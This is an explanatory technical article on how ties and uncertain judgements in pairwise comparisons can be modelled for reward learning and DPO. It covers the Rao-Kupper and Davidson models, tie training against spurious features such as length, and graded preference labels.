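Suppose 100 raters compare two clips without a tie button, and 60 pick the first. Another 100 raters compare a different pair with a tie button, and 24 pick the first clip, 72 call a tie and 4 pick the second. If each tie counts as half a win for each clip, the first clip in each pair gets 60% of the wins, and the Bradley-Terry model learns the same score difference of 0.41 for both pairs.

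But the two results mean different things. In the first group, raters often disagreed about which clip was better. In the second, most raters saw no difference, but those who did favoured the first clip by six to one. A half-half label loses this distinction, because on average it has the same effect as picking the winner by coin flip. It also gives no way to predict how often a pair will tie.

### A threshold for noticing a difference

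Rao and Kupper's model assumes that a rater perceives the true difference d between two items plus some random error. In the Bradley-Terry model, the rater picks the first item whenever this perceived difference is above zero. If the errors follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution, this happens with probability 1/(1 + e^(-d)).

Rao and Kupper argued that some judges' perception isn't sharp enough to detect small differences. In their model, the rater names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than a threshold a, and otherwise calls a tie:

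P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(a - d))

P(second wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(a + d))

P(tie) = (e^(2a) - 1) × P(first wins) × P(second wins)

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry curve shifted right by the threshold a. The third is 1 minus the sum of the two win probabilities. When the threshold is zero, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Papers usually give the tie parameter as ν = e^a, so ν = 3 means a threshold of about 1.10.

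The best fit for the second group of raters has a threshold of 2.17 and a score difference of 1.01. Under this fit, their answers reflect a sizeable difference that most of them failed to notice.

The threshold doesn't cover "can't tell" answers. In this model, ties become rarer as the true difference grows, but a rater who can't see one of the pendulums can't judge, however large the difference is.

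### Keeping the odds between the two winners

Davidson started from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, which implies that a new option should not change the relative odds of the existing ones. Here, the first item should be e^d times as likely to win as the second, with or without a tie button. Rao and Kupper's model breaks this rule. With ν = 3 and d = 1, the first item is 4.4 times as likely to win as the second, but the axiom requires 2.7 times.

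Davidson also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product:

P(tie) = 2ν × √(P(first wins) × P(second wins))

These two conditions determine the whole model. By the choice axiom, P(second wins) is e^(-d) × P(first wins), so P(tie) is 2ν × e^(-d/2) × P(first wins). Since the three probabilities add up to 1,

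P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(-d) + 2ν × e^(-d/2))

At ν = 0, Davidson's model is the Bradley-Terry model. In the second group, raters who named a winner favoured the first clip by six to one, so Davidson's model gives d = ln 6, or 1.79, with ν = 3.67.

The next table compares the models at commonly used settings, with ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. Each cell gives the probabilities that the first item wins, that the two tie, and that the second wins.

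| Score difference d | Bradley-Terry | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 / - / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 / - / 0.27 | 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.47 / 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.88 / - / 0.12 | 0.71 / 0.25 / 0.04 | 0.53 / 0.39 / 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.95 / - / 0.05 | 0.87 / 0.11 / 0.02 | 0.67 / 0.30 / 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.98 / - / 0.02 | 0.95 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.78 / 0.21 / 0.01 |

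Both models predict that half of all equal pairs will tie, but ties fade more slowly in Davidson's as the difference grows.

The choice between the two models matters when a developer discards ties. If Davidson's model is correct, fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the remaining decisive labels still gives the correct score differences, given enough data. If Rao and Kupper's model is correct, the fit exaggerates those differences, because raters named a winner mainly when the difference seemed large. With a true difference of d = 1 and ν = 3, the decisive labels alone would imply a difference of 1.47.

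The models also differ on whether a tie button makes decisive labels more accurate. At d = 1, a rater who has to choose picks the better item 73% of the time. With a tie button, Rao and Kupper's model predicts that 81% of decisive labels will be correct, while Davidson's predicts no change. A developer could test this by showing the same pairs to two groups of raters and giving only one group the button.

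### How ties and wins move the scores

In both models, the loss on a tie is minus the logarithm of P(tie), which is lowest at d = 0. Training on a tie therefore pulls the scores together, as a half-half label does, but not equally hard. The slope of the loss is

Rao-Kupper: P(first wins) - P(second wins)

Davidson: half of P(first wins) - P(second wins)

The Davidson rule also gives the slope for a half-half label if the two probabilities come from the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how strongly each label changes the score difference, with ν = 3 and ν = 1 as before. The win columns assume the labelled winner is the first item, which already has the higher score.

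| d | Win, Bradley-Terry | Win, Rao-Kupper | Win, Davidson | Tie, half-half | Tie, Rao-Kupper | Tie, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.38 |

Rao-Kupper applies the strongest correction on ties, with a slope that approaches 1 when the scores are very far apart. A win also pushes the scores apart more than it does in Bradley-Terry, because a win is stronger evidence when the rater could have called a tie. Davidson's model applies the gentlest correction on ties, but the push from a win fades more slowly as the gap between the scores grows.

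At ν = 1, Davidson's model is half-half labelling in another form. The denominator of its win probability becomes (1 + e^(-d/2))², so the win probability is the square of the Bradley-Terry probability for half the difference. It's as if the rater judged the pair twice, with half the usual difference each time, and called a tie when the two verdicts disagreed.

At ν = 1, the Davidson loss for a decisive label at score difference d is exactly twice the Bradley-Terry loss at d/2. For a tie, it is twice the half-half loss at d/2, minus a constant that doesn't affect training. If nothing else restricts the size of the scores, the Davidson model therefore learns the same ranking as half-half labels, with score differences twice as large. The rescaling that Christiano and colleagues used would have removed that factor of two. Davidson's model offers something new only if a developer uses another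 value of ν or the model's predicted tie probabilities.

### Choosing the tie parameter

One way to set ν is to decide how often equally good items should tie. If that share is x, the values are

Rao-Kupper: ν = (1 + x) / (1 - x)

Davidson: ν = x / (1 - x)

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) assume in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that raters call two equal items a tie half the time, which gives the settings of 3 and 1 used above. If raters called 80% of equal pairs a tie, the settings would be 9 and 4.

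A developer can also fit ν during training, choosing the value that makes the observed answers most probable. Using a single value for everyone is a simplification, since one rater may call a tie where another sees a slight difference. The model also fits people's answers better than a synthetic oracle's. The Atari oracle calls a tie every time two totals are equal, but with ν = 3 the model never gives a tie more than a 50% chance. If training could adjust ν freely, it would keep raising both ν and the scores to fit the oracle's perfectly consistent answers, so the developer would need to limit one of them.

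### A robot that offers "About Equal"

Robots that learn one person's preferences can't ask thousands of questions, so it matters a lot that the person can answer each one. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a household robot learning how fast a person wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. It could halve the range by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but nobody could tell the two speeds apart.

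Their robot scores behaviour by adding up weighted features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, and estimates the weights from people's answers. It can let people choose a third answer, "About Equal". The formula for this answer has the same form as Rao and Kupper's, with the threshold renamed the minimum perceivable difference. The researchers set it to 1, so two equally good behaviours would get "About Equal" 46% of the time. At a score difference of 1, the option reduces wrong answers from 27% to 12%, and 38% of answers are ties.

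The paper mainly compares two ways of choosing questions. The older method, volume removal, picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate sets of weights. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same behaviour twice gets the best possible score by this measure, because each answer then has a probability of exactly one half, even though the answer reveals nothing.

Their alternative, information gain, is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the person's own expected uncertainty. It favours questions that the person finds easy but whose answers the robot can't predict. Two identical behaviours get the lowest possible value, because the person is as unsure of the answer as the robot is.

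The researchers simulated 100 users with random weights on each of four tasks, which included driving a car, tossing objects into baskets and reaching with a robot arm. The "About Equal" option consistently reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. It helped volume removal greatly, partly because a pair of identical behaviours was no longer the best possible question. Information gain still did better than volume removal, with or without the option.

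Offering "About Equal" could have helped just by preventing bad guesses, so the researchers also ran a version that offered the option but ignored those answers. Using the answers improved learning in the driving, tossing and reaching tasks, and made very little difference in the fourth, an abstract control problem. This is fairly direct evidence that ties contain useful information, at least when the robot has the right model of the user, as it did here because the simulated users answered according to the same formula that the robot used to interpret them.

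A further test relaxed that assumption slightly by giving each simulated user a threshold between 0 and 2 that the robot did not know. The robot learned more slowly than with a known threshold but still faster than with forced choices. The simulated users still followed the Rao-Kupper formula, however, so the test did not cover cases where that model is wrong.

The study with real people didn't test the "About Equal" option. Fifteen people judged the simulated driving and tossing, and twelve judged a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order and had to choose one of the two behaviours each time. They rated the information-gain questions as easier and preferred the driving and tossing behaviour that resulted. In those two tasks, they also reported more pairs they couldn't tell apart when the questions came from volume removal. This suggests people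 would have used an "About Equal" button, but it doesn't show that their answers would have improved the robot's learning.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) includes the same comparison in a larger system that starts from demonstrations. Simulated users could again answer "About Equal", but the people who compared the two ways of choosing questions had to pick a winner.

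### How ignoring ties shrinks the scores

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what happens if raters follow Rao and Kupper's model but the developer fits Bradley-Terry. They assume that raters without a tie button choose at random whenever they would have called a tie. The fitted model then predicts that the first item wins with probability

P(first wins) + half of P(tie)

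where both terms come from the Rao-Kupper model. Solving for the score difference gives

learned d = true d + ln[(2ν + (1 + ν²) × e^(-d)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν × e^(-d))]

with the true d on the right. The added term always has the opposite sign to the true difference, so the learned difference is too small. With ν = 3, a true difference of 1 becomes 0.77, and a true difference of 4 becomes 3.51. Half-half labels cause the same shrinkage.

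Liu and colleagues also prove that the error cannot exceed ln((1 + ν²) / 2ν). The table shows this limit and the effect on very close pairs, calculated from their formula.

| ν | Equal pairs that tie | Shrinkage for very close pairs | Largest possible error in d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 0.22 |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 67% | 44% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 82% | 67% | 1.62 |

Score differences shrink by a larger percentage for close pairs than for distant ones, so rescaling the scores would not fix the problem. The learned scores understate how much small improvements are worth compared with large ones, although the better item in each pair still gets the higher score.

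The formula can't hold exactly for every pair at once. If ν = 3 and three responses are each better than the last by 1, the two neighbouring differences shrink to 0.77 each. That puts the first and last responses 1.54 apart, but the formula gives 1.61 for that pair. The inconsistency is small, but a reward model trained on many overlapping pairs can only fit them approximately.

In a simulation with a known true reward, fitting the Rao-Kupper model gave a smaller average error than fitting Bradley-Terry, by 0.021 at ν = 2, 0.024 at ν = 5 and 0.035 at ν = 10. The gap grew with ν, as the theory predicts, but was small in all three cases.

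The researchers also adjusted DPO to correct the error in an existing dataset without ties, about 160,000 comparisons published by Anthropic. For a very small language model, the share of test pairs ranked correctly rose from 53% to 60% at ν = 5. The theory can't easily explain this gain, because the error it describes doesn't change which response in a pair ranks higher. A larger model trained with the correction won 54% to 56% of comparisons against one trained with plain DPO, counting only those with a clear winner.

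Liu and colleagues' last experiment used explicit ties, labelled by two language models. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B judged whether the responses in pairs from the Anthropic data were equally good. Llama marked 847 pairs as ties and Qwen marked 3,553, so evidently the two models' thresholds for a tie were very different. Liu and colleagues then trained one language model with plain DPO and another with a Rao-Kupper version, and varied the share of ties in the training data. The Rao-Kupper version won more often as that share rose, and clearly beat plain DPO when every pair was a tie.

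That last result looks stronger than it is. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the trained model is to write it than a reference model is, and the reference is normally the model from which training starts. Every score difference d is therefore zero at the beginning. A tie has no effect at d = 0, so training the Rao-Kupper version on only ties should leave the language model unchanged. Its win over plain DPO then probably shows that not training at all is better than training on arbitrary winners.

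Liu and colleagues name the lack of a dataset in which people had marked ties as their main limitation. They found it too expensive to collect one, so they couldn't check whether people call ties the way the Rao-Kupper model assumes.

### Near-equal responses in language-model training

Developers of language models often avoid the question by leaving pairs of near-equal responses out of the training data. Chen and colleagues report that the Llama 3 team used only pairs in which raters had marked one response as better or significantly better. The Qwen2 team generated several responses to each prompt and had a reward model select the best and the worst, so few close pairs arose. Chen and colleagues consider it wasteful to leave out near-equal pairs, since raters' judgements are expensive to collect.

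They tested the alternative by adding near-equal pairs to DPO training. For translation, a language model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic measure, scored them against a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring versions formed a clear pair. The two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half the training pairs were ties.

For summarization, they used an existing dataset in which every pair had a winner. They first trained a model on the full dataset with DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest score difference for each prompt as a tie. About 15% of the pairs became ties.

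Adding these pairs to plain DPO made the translations and summaries worse. It also kept the trained model closer to the starting model in KL divergence, a measure of how much two models' probabilities for possible responses differ. This second effect follows from the theory of DPO. If two responses are equally good, the ideal trained model keeps the starting model's ratio between their probabilities, so each tie limits how far training can move the model. The effect was stronger in translation, where ties were more common.

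Chen and colleagues then replaced the Bradley-Terry model inside DPO with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. Trained with the same tied pairs, both versions did about as well as plain DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the starting model. The next table gives the average score difference on new translation pairs (standard deviation in brackets), with DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model at its lowest setting.

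| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 (12.0) | 0.7 (13.2) |
| Plain DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 (3.3) | 0.4 (4.8) |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 (4.3) | 0.0 (1.3) |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 (5.8) | 0.0 (2.0) |

Plain DPO, trained without ties, produced a model that often gave one of two near-equal translations a probability close to 1 of being better. The average difference on tied pairs was close to zero only because large positive and negative values cancelled out. The tie-aware versions gave most tied pairs a small difference.

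The scores from the Rao-Kupper version of DPO were also better for telling ties from clear pairs. With ν = 3, the Rao-Kupper model makes a tie the most likely outcome when the score difference is below about 0.85. Applied to the scores from plain DPO trained on clear pairs, this rule correctly classified 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of ties. With the scores from the Rao-Kupper version, it correctly classified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties.

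In the version of their paper published at NeurIPS, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a test on mathematical reasoning and reported that the tie-aware methods improved on plain DPO in both mathematics and translation. According to Chen's conference slides, the researchers took eight answers to each maths problem and, if all eight were correct, used a random pair of them as a tie. The starting model already scored 70.9%, so it must have been able to solve many of the problems reliably. Chen attributes the improvement to the model better preserving correct answers. That fits the theory, since training on a tie between two correct answers discourages the model from making either much less likely relative to the other.

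In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose another extension of Bradley-Terry that accounts for ties. They see frequent ties and inconsistent labels as weaknesses of standard DPO.

In the translation and summarization experiments, plain DPO was trained on tied pairs with one response in each pair labelled the winner. In translation, the winner was the version with the higher BLEURT score, even if the gap was negligible. Many of these labels were probably little better than random, but training gave them the same weight as clear wins. The tie-aware versions had both better labels and a different formula, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two prevented the loss in performance.

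The algebra suggests that the labels were enough for the Davidson version. At ν = 1, this version is equivalent to plain DPO with half-half labels and half the penalty for moving away from the starting model, except that its loss is doubled, which a lower learning rate can offset. The Rao-Kupper version has no such equivalent, but it performed similarly. A fairer test would give plain DPO half-half labels and use pairs that people had marked as ties, instead of pairs found equal using an automatic score, an earlier model or an answer key.

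## Can ties be added on purpose to stop a model rewarding the wrong things?

Adding pairs of equally good responses can make a model rely less on features that merely correlate with quality. Researchers have shown this only in controlled tests, where they knew which responses were equally good. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) calls the method tie training.

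Adding ties on purpose is meant to stop a model rewarding spurious features, such as length, formatting and agreeing with the user, which correlate with being preferred but don't make a response better. If longer answers tend to be more complete, raters will often pick them, and the model may learn to reward length. It could then prefer a padded answer to a better short one.

In tie training, a developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt that are equally good but differ in some other way, such as length. The developer then adds them to the training data as ordinary comparisons, either picking each winner by coin flip or entering each pair twice, with a different winner each time. The loss function stays the same. On average, these labels act like 50/50 labels, so pairs that differ in length reduce the weight the reward model puts on length.

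### What the theorems prove

The theorems cover models that add up weighted features, as in the gold and blue-room example. They assume that raters' preferences depend only on the features that determine quality, and that score differences stay well below 1, so that the Bradley-Terry curve is almost a straight line. The theorems apply to both DPO and ordinary reward models, which use the same loss.

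Under the first theorem, a reward model generally gives spurious features some weight, even with unlimited decisive labels. This happens when winners have more of the spurious feature on average, or when the feature is correlated with quality and gets some of the weight that belongs to quality.

Suppose a reward model has one quality feature and one spurious feature, length. Both are scaled so that the squared difference between two responses averages 1, and the product of the quality and length differences averages 0.5. On average, the preferred response is 0.2 ahead on quality and 0.15 ahead on length. The formula in the paper gives a weight of 0.33 on quality and 0.13 on length. More data from the same source would only make the estimates of these averages more precise.

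However, if winners were 0.10 ahead on length, length would get no weight, because its link with quality would fully explain that lead (0.5 × 0.2). The two effects cancel whenever raters follow the Bradley-Terry model using the same quality features as the reward model and the size of the weights is not limited. Under those conditions, unlimited data would remove the spurious weight.

Real data is unlikely to be that tidy. A model usually detects quality imperfectly, so length can give it extra information about which response won. Training also stops before the weights settle, and its first step raises the weight on any feature that winners have more of. In one linear simulation, Moya and colleagues generated labels from quality alone. The spurious weights rose too far and then drifted down, but were still above their predicted level after 15,000 steps.

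A spurious weight does little harm while the correlation lasts. The second theorem splits the shortfall in performance after training into two parts. One comes from limited data and shrinks as the data set grows. The other comes from the change in correlations, and more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

The third theorem shows that ties shrink the spurious weights overall. In the example, suppose a quarter of the training pairs are ties with equal quality and an average squared length difference of 3. The weight on length falls from 0.13 to 0.06, and the weight on quality rises from 0.33 to 0.37. A model without access to length would put a weight of 0.40 on quality, so the ties restore some of the weight that quality loses when the model can use length.

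The proof needs one more condition, which is that the ties don't indirectly strengthen the pull towards spurious features through their correlation with quality. In the simplest case, the share of the spurious weight that remains is at most

(1 - t) / (1 - t + r × t)

where t is the tie share and r is how many times more the spurious features vary in the ties than in ordinary pairs. With r = 5, the limit is 64% at a tie share of 10%, 32% at 30% and 17% at 50%. Simulations of linear models matched this formula closely, with spurious weights falling to about a third of their former size at a tie share of 30%.

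### Neural networks and hotel choices

The formula doesn't apply exactly to neural networks, so Moya and colleagues tested whether these networks behave similarly. They passed quality and spurious features through a fixed random network, which mixed them, and trained a small neural network on the result. They then reversed the spurious correlations and measured how often the trained network scored the better item higher.

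Without ties, accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the network was mostly following the spurious features. When ties made up a quarter of the training set, accuracy reached about 70% by 32,000 pairs. With very small training sets, the ties made little visible difference.

The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and descriptions of invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, including the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, had no effect on quality but almost always matched it in the training data.

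All the models trained on 5,000 decisive pairs, and some also trained on about 2,140 ties, which made up 30% of their training pairs. In high-contrast ties, one of two similarly good hotels had the most attractive spurious details and the other had the least attractive, and the winner was chosen at random. In low-contrast ties, the spurious details still followed quality, so they were nearly the same for both hotels. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

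| Training data | Correlations as in training | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| Low-contrast ties | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| Ties, about 10% of them high-contrast | 91 | 84 | 82 |
| Ties, about 25% of them high-contrast | 89 | 83 | 83 |
| High-contrast ties | 92 | 83 | 87 |

High-contrast ties raised accuracy by 23 percentage points when the correlations were reversed and did not lower it under training conditions. But the model evidently still used the spurious details, because a model that ignored them would score about the same in all three tests.

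This model did better with reversed correlations than with none because reversed details always oppose quality in proportion to how much two hotels differ in it. A small spurious weight therefore narrows the gap between the hotels' scores without changing their order, whereas random details can change the order when the hotels are close in quality.

Even a few ties helped. In a separate test with reversed correlations, accuracy rose from 64% without ties to about 75% with 10% ties and 86% with 50% ties.

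### Choosing which ties to add

Because a tie teaches the model nothing if it already scores the two responses equally, *Selective Tie Learning* describes a way to pick ties before training on them:

1. Train a model on the decisive pairs alone.
2. Use it to calculate the score difference for every candidate tie.
3. Keep the ties with the largest differences, whichever response scores higher.
4. Train a new model from the original starting point on the decisive pairs and the chosen ties.

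A tie is more useful when the model's scores differ widely, because training on it changes the scores more and is more likely to reduce the model's reliance on the spurious features it uses most. If the differences in spurious features follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same pattern of variation as in ordinary pairs, the expected benefit is proportional to d × tanh(d/2), where d is the score difference and tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1. A tie with a score difference of 2 should then help about 12 times as much as one with a difference of 0.5.

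The researchers tested the method on a new version of the hotel task and on real pairs of safe and unsafe responses, into which they inserted small blue diamond emojis. In training, the safe response usually had more diamonds. Each tie paired a safe response with the same text without diamonds.

The next table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly when the correlations are reversed. The Llama results are averages over three runs, while the Qwen results come from a single run.

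| Model and task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest score differences | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, hotels | 74.6 | 92.1 | 95.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, emojis | 59.3 | 68.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, hotels | 27.2 | 62.6 | About 82 |
| Qwen3-4B, emojis | 63.4 | 71.1 | About 80 |

Without ties, Llama scored 30.5% on the hotels and Qwen 12.7%. In all four cases, choosing ties by score difference beat choosing them at random. A more demanding method, which also estimated whether each tie would push in a helpful direction, did about as well as score difference alone for Llama on hotels and worse on emojis.

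In the emoji experiment, adding all 2,000 ties also lowered Llama's accuracy under training conditions from 96.1% to 92.6%. That drop is reasonable to accept if the correlation is likely to break later, but if it never breaks, the ties only make the model less accurate.

Adding many ties to a model that had already finished training worked less well than starting training afresh with them. With all 2,000 ties, Llama scored 80.2% on the reversed hotel test when training continued from the finished model and 95.3% when training started afresh. With only 100 ties, continuing worked better (67.3% against 55.9%).

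This selection method could backfire with real raters. The ties in these experiments were equal by construction, so a large score difference could only come from spurious features. If a rater calls two unequal responses a tie, the model may correctly give them very different scores. Picking the ties with the largest score differences would then select for the rater's mistakes.

### Who decides that two responses are equal?

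A formula determined which of the invented hotels were equally good. Real responses have no such formula, and Moya and colleagues leave open how to build ties automatically. But their theory shows that small errors do little damage, as long as the tied responses differ much more in spurious features than in quality.

In one linear simulation, the squared quality difference averaged 0.1 in the ties and 1 in ordinary pairs, while the squared spurious difference in the ties averaged 5. By the paper's formula, at a tie share of 30%, these imperfect ties shrink the quality weights by less than 5% compared with exact ties. If the tied responses differed in quality as much as ordinary pairs do, the quality weights would shrink by about a third. "Can't tell" answers are therefore a poor source of ties, because the two responses may differ greatly in quality.

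Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, suggest giving human or AI raters a button for "about equally good". They have the impression that some companies already collect such answers but leave them out of training. They also suggest asking a language model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, then having raters check the result. A developer wouldn't need to know which spurious features matter, because varied changes would probably cover many of them.

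RRM, a method for training reward models that Tianqi Liu and colleagues published in 2025, takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current prompt. The idea is presumably that neither answers the question, so neither deserves a higher score for being longer or better formatted. No one has to judge whether the responses are equal, so these ties take little effort to add, and they cover many features at once.

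But the responses in an RRM pair usually differ in more than spurious features. If only one is accurate and well argued, the tie also lowers the weight on those qualities. *Selective Tie Learning* points out that the theorems therefore don't cover these pairs, and the paper doesn't test such pairs. Empty clips from games with rare rewards have a similar limitation, since nobody chose them to differ in a particular feature.

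### What if the judge has the same bias?

If a judge overrates length, training on the judge's ties will make the model overrate it too. Suppose the judge's impression of a response is its quality plus half its length. A response that is one unit longer then ties with one that is half a unit better. To give both the same score, the model must put half as much weight on length as on quality. Training on these ties would therefore lower the model's length weight if it started above half the quality weight, but raise it if it started below.

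In the online discussion of the post, a reader asked how the method could separate good responses from ones that only look good to a fallible person. Thornley and colleagues replied that tie training is for models that learn the wrong goal from correct labels, not for correcting wrong labels.

The reader then described a more realistic case, in which a quick judgement might have a correlation of 0.8 with real quality and a careful one 0.95. A developer could use quick judgements for most of the data and careful ones to find ties. The researchers agreed that this could make the model rely less on whatever misleads a quick judge, but couldn't make the model better than the careful judgement. Nobody in the discussion had tested the idea.

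The same reader thought it was a bit of a cheat to fix a spurious correlation by changing the data to weaken it. Thornley and colleagues accept that the method changes the data, but say it is an especially easy way to do so. A developer who knew that the model overrated length could instead collect pairs in which the shorter response was better. The model would learn more from each of these pairs than from a tie, but they only work for features that someone has identified and can measure. Too many of them could also make the model penalize length, whereas ties stop changing the weight on length once it reaches zero.

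Another option is for the judge to look closely at two nearly equal responses and pick the slightly better one. The post argues against this because spurious features are most likely to sway a judge when the real difference is tiny. If the longer response usually won these comparisons, the new labels would teach the reward model to put more weight on length. Random labels avoid that risk, though the judge still has to recognise when two responses are close.

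### Extra data and artificial tests

The hotel models trained with ties had 7,140 training pairs, while the model trained without ties had 5,000, so the extra data could have caused some of the improvement. Thornley and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Extra decisive pairs didn't help the small neural network when correlations were reversed, and high-contrast ties led to 87% accuracy on the reversed hotel test, compared with 77% for the same number of low-contrast ties.

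The second reason is stronger because it comes from the language model itself. The later results on choosing ties support it and show that the type of tie matters, since 500 well-chosen ties beat 500 random ones by 17.5 percentage points for Llama on hotels. But neither comparison shows how much of the improvement from low-contrast ties came from having more data. Measuring that would require a run with 2,140 extra decisive pairs.

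It's less clear whether the results carry over to real preference data. The language models were small, and the researchers added the spurious correlations themselves. In the hotel task, all seven spurious details usually became more attractive or less attractive together, so a single tie could act against all of them. Length, flattery and formatting don't vary together as consistently, so realistic data might require a much larger set of ties. The emoji task used real responses, and choosing ties carefully produced smaller gains there. For future work, Thornley and colleagues list tests with larger models, real data and known problems such as excessive length and flattery.

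### Why did tied pairs make translations worse?

Chen and colleagues found that adding near-equal pairs to plain DPO made translations and summaries worse, which may seem to conflict with tie training. They had named a winner in each pair, while tie training picks one at random. This difference probably explains only part of the result, because naming the winner of a near-tie is close to a coin flip. Naming a winner would do more harm if the automatic score used for translations consistently favoured a certain style, because the close pairs would then all push the model toward that style.

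The performance measure probably matters more. Chen and colleagues judged the text their models wrote, without changing any spurious correlations. The tests of tie training measured how well models ranked two existing responses, where a score difference of 0.2 counts as much as one of 2. Ties keep a model close to its starting point, which can limit how much its writing improves without changing how it ranks responses. On the first hotel task, ties didn't improve rankings either until the correlations changed.

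Staying close to the starting model can't be the whole explanation, though, because Chen and colleagues' tie-aware versions also stayed close and still wrote well. Those versions didn't treat near-equal pairs as clear wins, so the labels may have caused some of the damage. The tie-training experiments measured only rankings, so a developer using the method on a language model would also need to check what the model writes.

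## How else can a rater's uncertainty be recorded?

A half-half label covers at least four situations. The two responses may be equally good. One may be better by too little for the rater to notice. The rater may suspect that one is much better but be unsure which. Or several raters may have clear preferences but split evenly between the two responses.

Suppose ten raters compare a short explanation with a detailed one. The average label is 0.5 whether they split five to five or all call it a tie.

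The reward model learns equal scores from either set of answers, because evenly split wins have the same total loss as half-half labels. But in the five-five split, no rater thought the responses were equal. A developer who kept separate counts of wins, ties and losses could tell the two cases apart, and might train one reward model for people who like short explanations and another for people who like detail. Separate counts wouldn't help a model that gives each response a single score, because it can only represent both cases as a score difference of zero. Most alternatives to the half-half label therefore record how strong a preference is or how sure the rater is, and do less to address disagreement between raters.

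### Answers between 0 and 1

A rater can give a number instead of choosing a button. If z is the answer, with 1 for a clear win by the first item and 0 for a clear win by the second, the stored target is (z, 1 - z). The usual loss is then lowest when P equals z, which means a score difference of

d = ln(z / (1 - z))

An answer of 0.7 favours a difference of 0.85, and 0.95 favours 2.94.

Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this for clips of simulated robots. A rater could enter any value, such as 0.87. In their experiments a synthetic oracle supplied the values, and when the first clip was better it used

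z = 0.5 + 0.5 × (better clip's reward - low) / (high - low)

Here, low and high are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the clips' rewards, and the fraction can't go below 0 or above 1. The formula doesn't use the worse clip's reward, so a near-tie can get a stronger label than a pair with a larger gap. If low is 0 and high is 100, clips with rewards of 90 and 89 get a target of 0.95, while clips with rewards of 20 and 0 get only 0.6.

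Even so, graded labels led to higher rewards than ordinary ones in four of five tasks, and to about the same reward in the fifth. With 1,400 labels, the swimming robot earned about 350 with graded labels and 300 with ordinary ones. One possible reason is that a clip with a high reward usually wins by more. If rewards were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a winner with 90 would beat a random loser by 45 on average, and a winner with 20 by only 10. The graded labels therefore also indicated roughly how good the winner was, which a decisive label doesn't. People may not be able to supply that information as accurately as the oracle did.

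### What does an answer of 0.7 mean?

A rater who answers 0.7 could be reporting how much better the first response is, how sure they are that it is better, or how many people would agree. Suppose two responses are identical except that one has a typo. The clean response is only slightly better, but the rater may be 99% sure that it is better, and nearly everyone would agree. Using 0.99 as the training target favours a score difference of 4.6, which is too large for such a small difference in quality.

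In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters in the instructions that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the first response. The developer could then use 0.75 as the target. This requires raters to guess other people's opinions, and the guesses need to be right on average. Liu and colleagues call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after a contest in which 787 guesses at an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below its actual weight.

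A developer could also ask several people and use the share who chose the first response:

z = number of raters who chose the first response / number of raters

If several raters compare the same pair, each only has to pick a winner, and the share who prefer each response shows the uncertainty. But a share of 7 out of 10 has a standard error of about 0.14, so the matching score difference could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.7. Those ten answers could also have covered ten different pairs. Asking several raters is most useful for finding out how much people disagree.

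A separate confidence rating can distinguish a tie from a "can't tell" answer. The rater gives a preference z and a confidence w from 0 to 1, and w multiplies the loss:

loss = w × (-z × ln P - (1 - z) × ln(1 - P))

A confident tie (z = 0.5, w = 1) pulls the two scores together at full weight. If a rater has no idea, they enter w = 0 and the pair has no effect. The developer doesn't need to decide in advance whether uncertain answers count. If the confidence rating set the target instead, "50% sure" would become a label of 0.5, the same as a confident tie.

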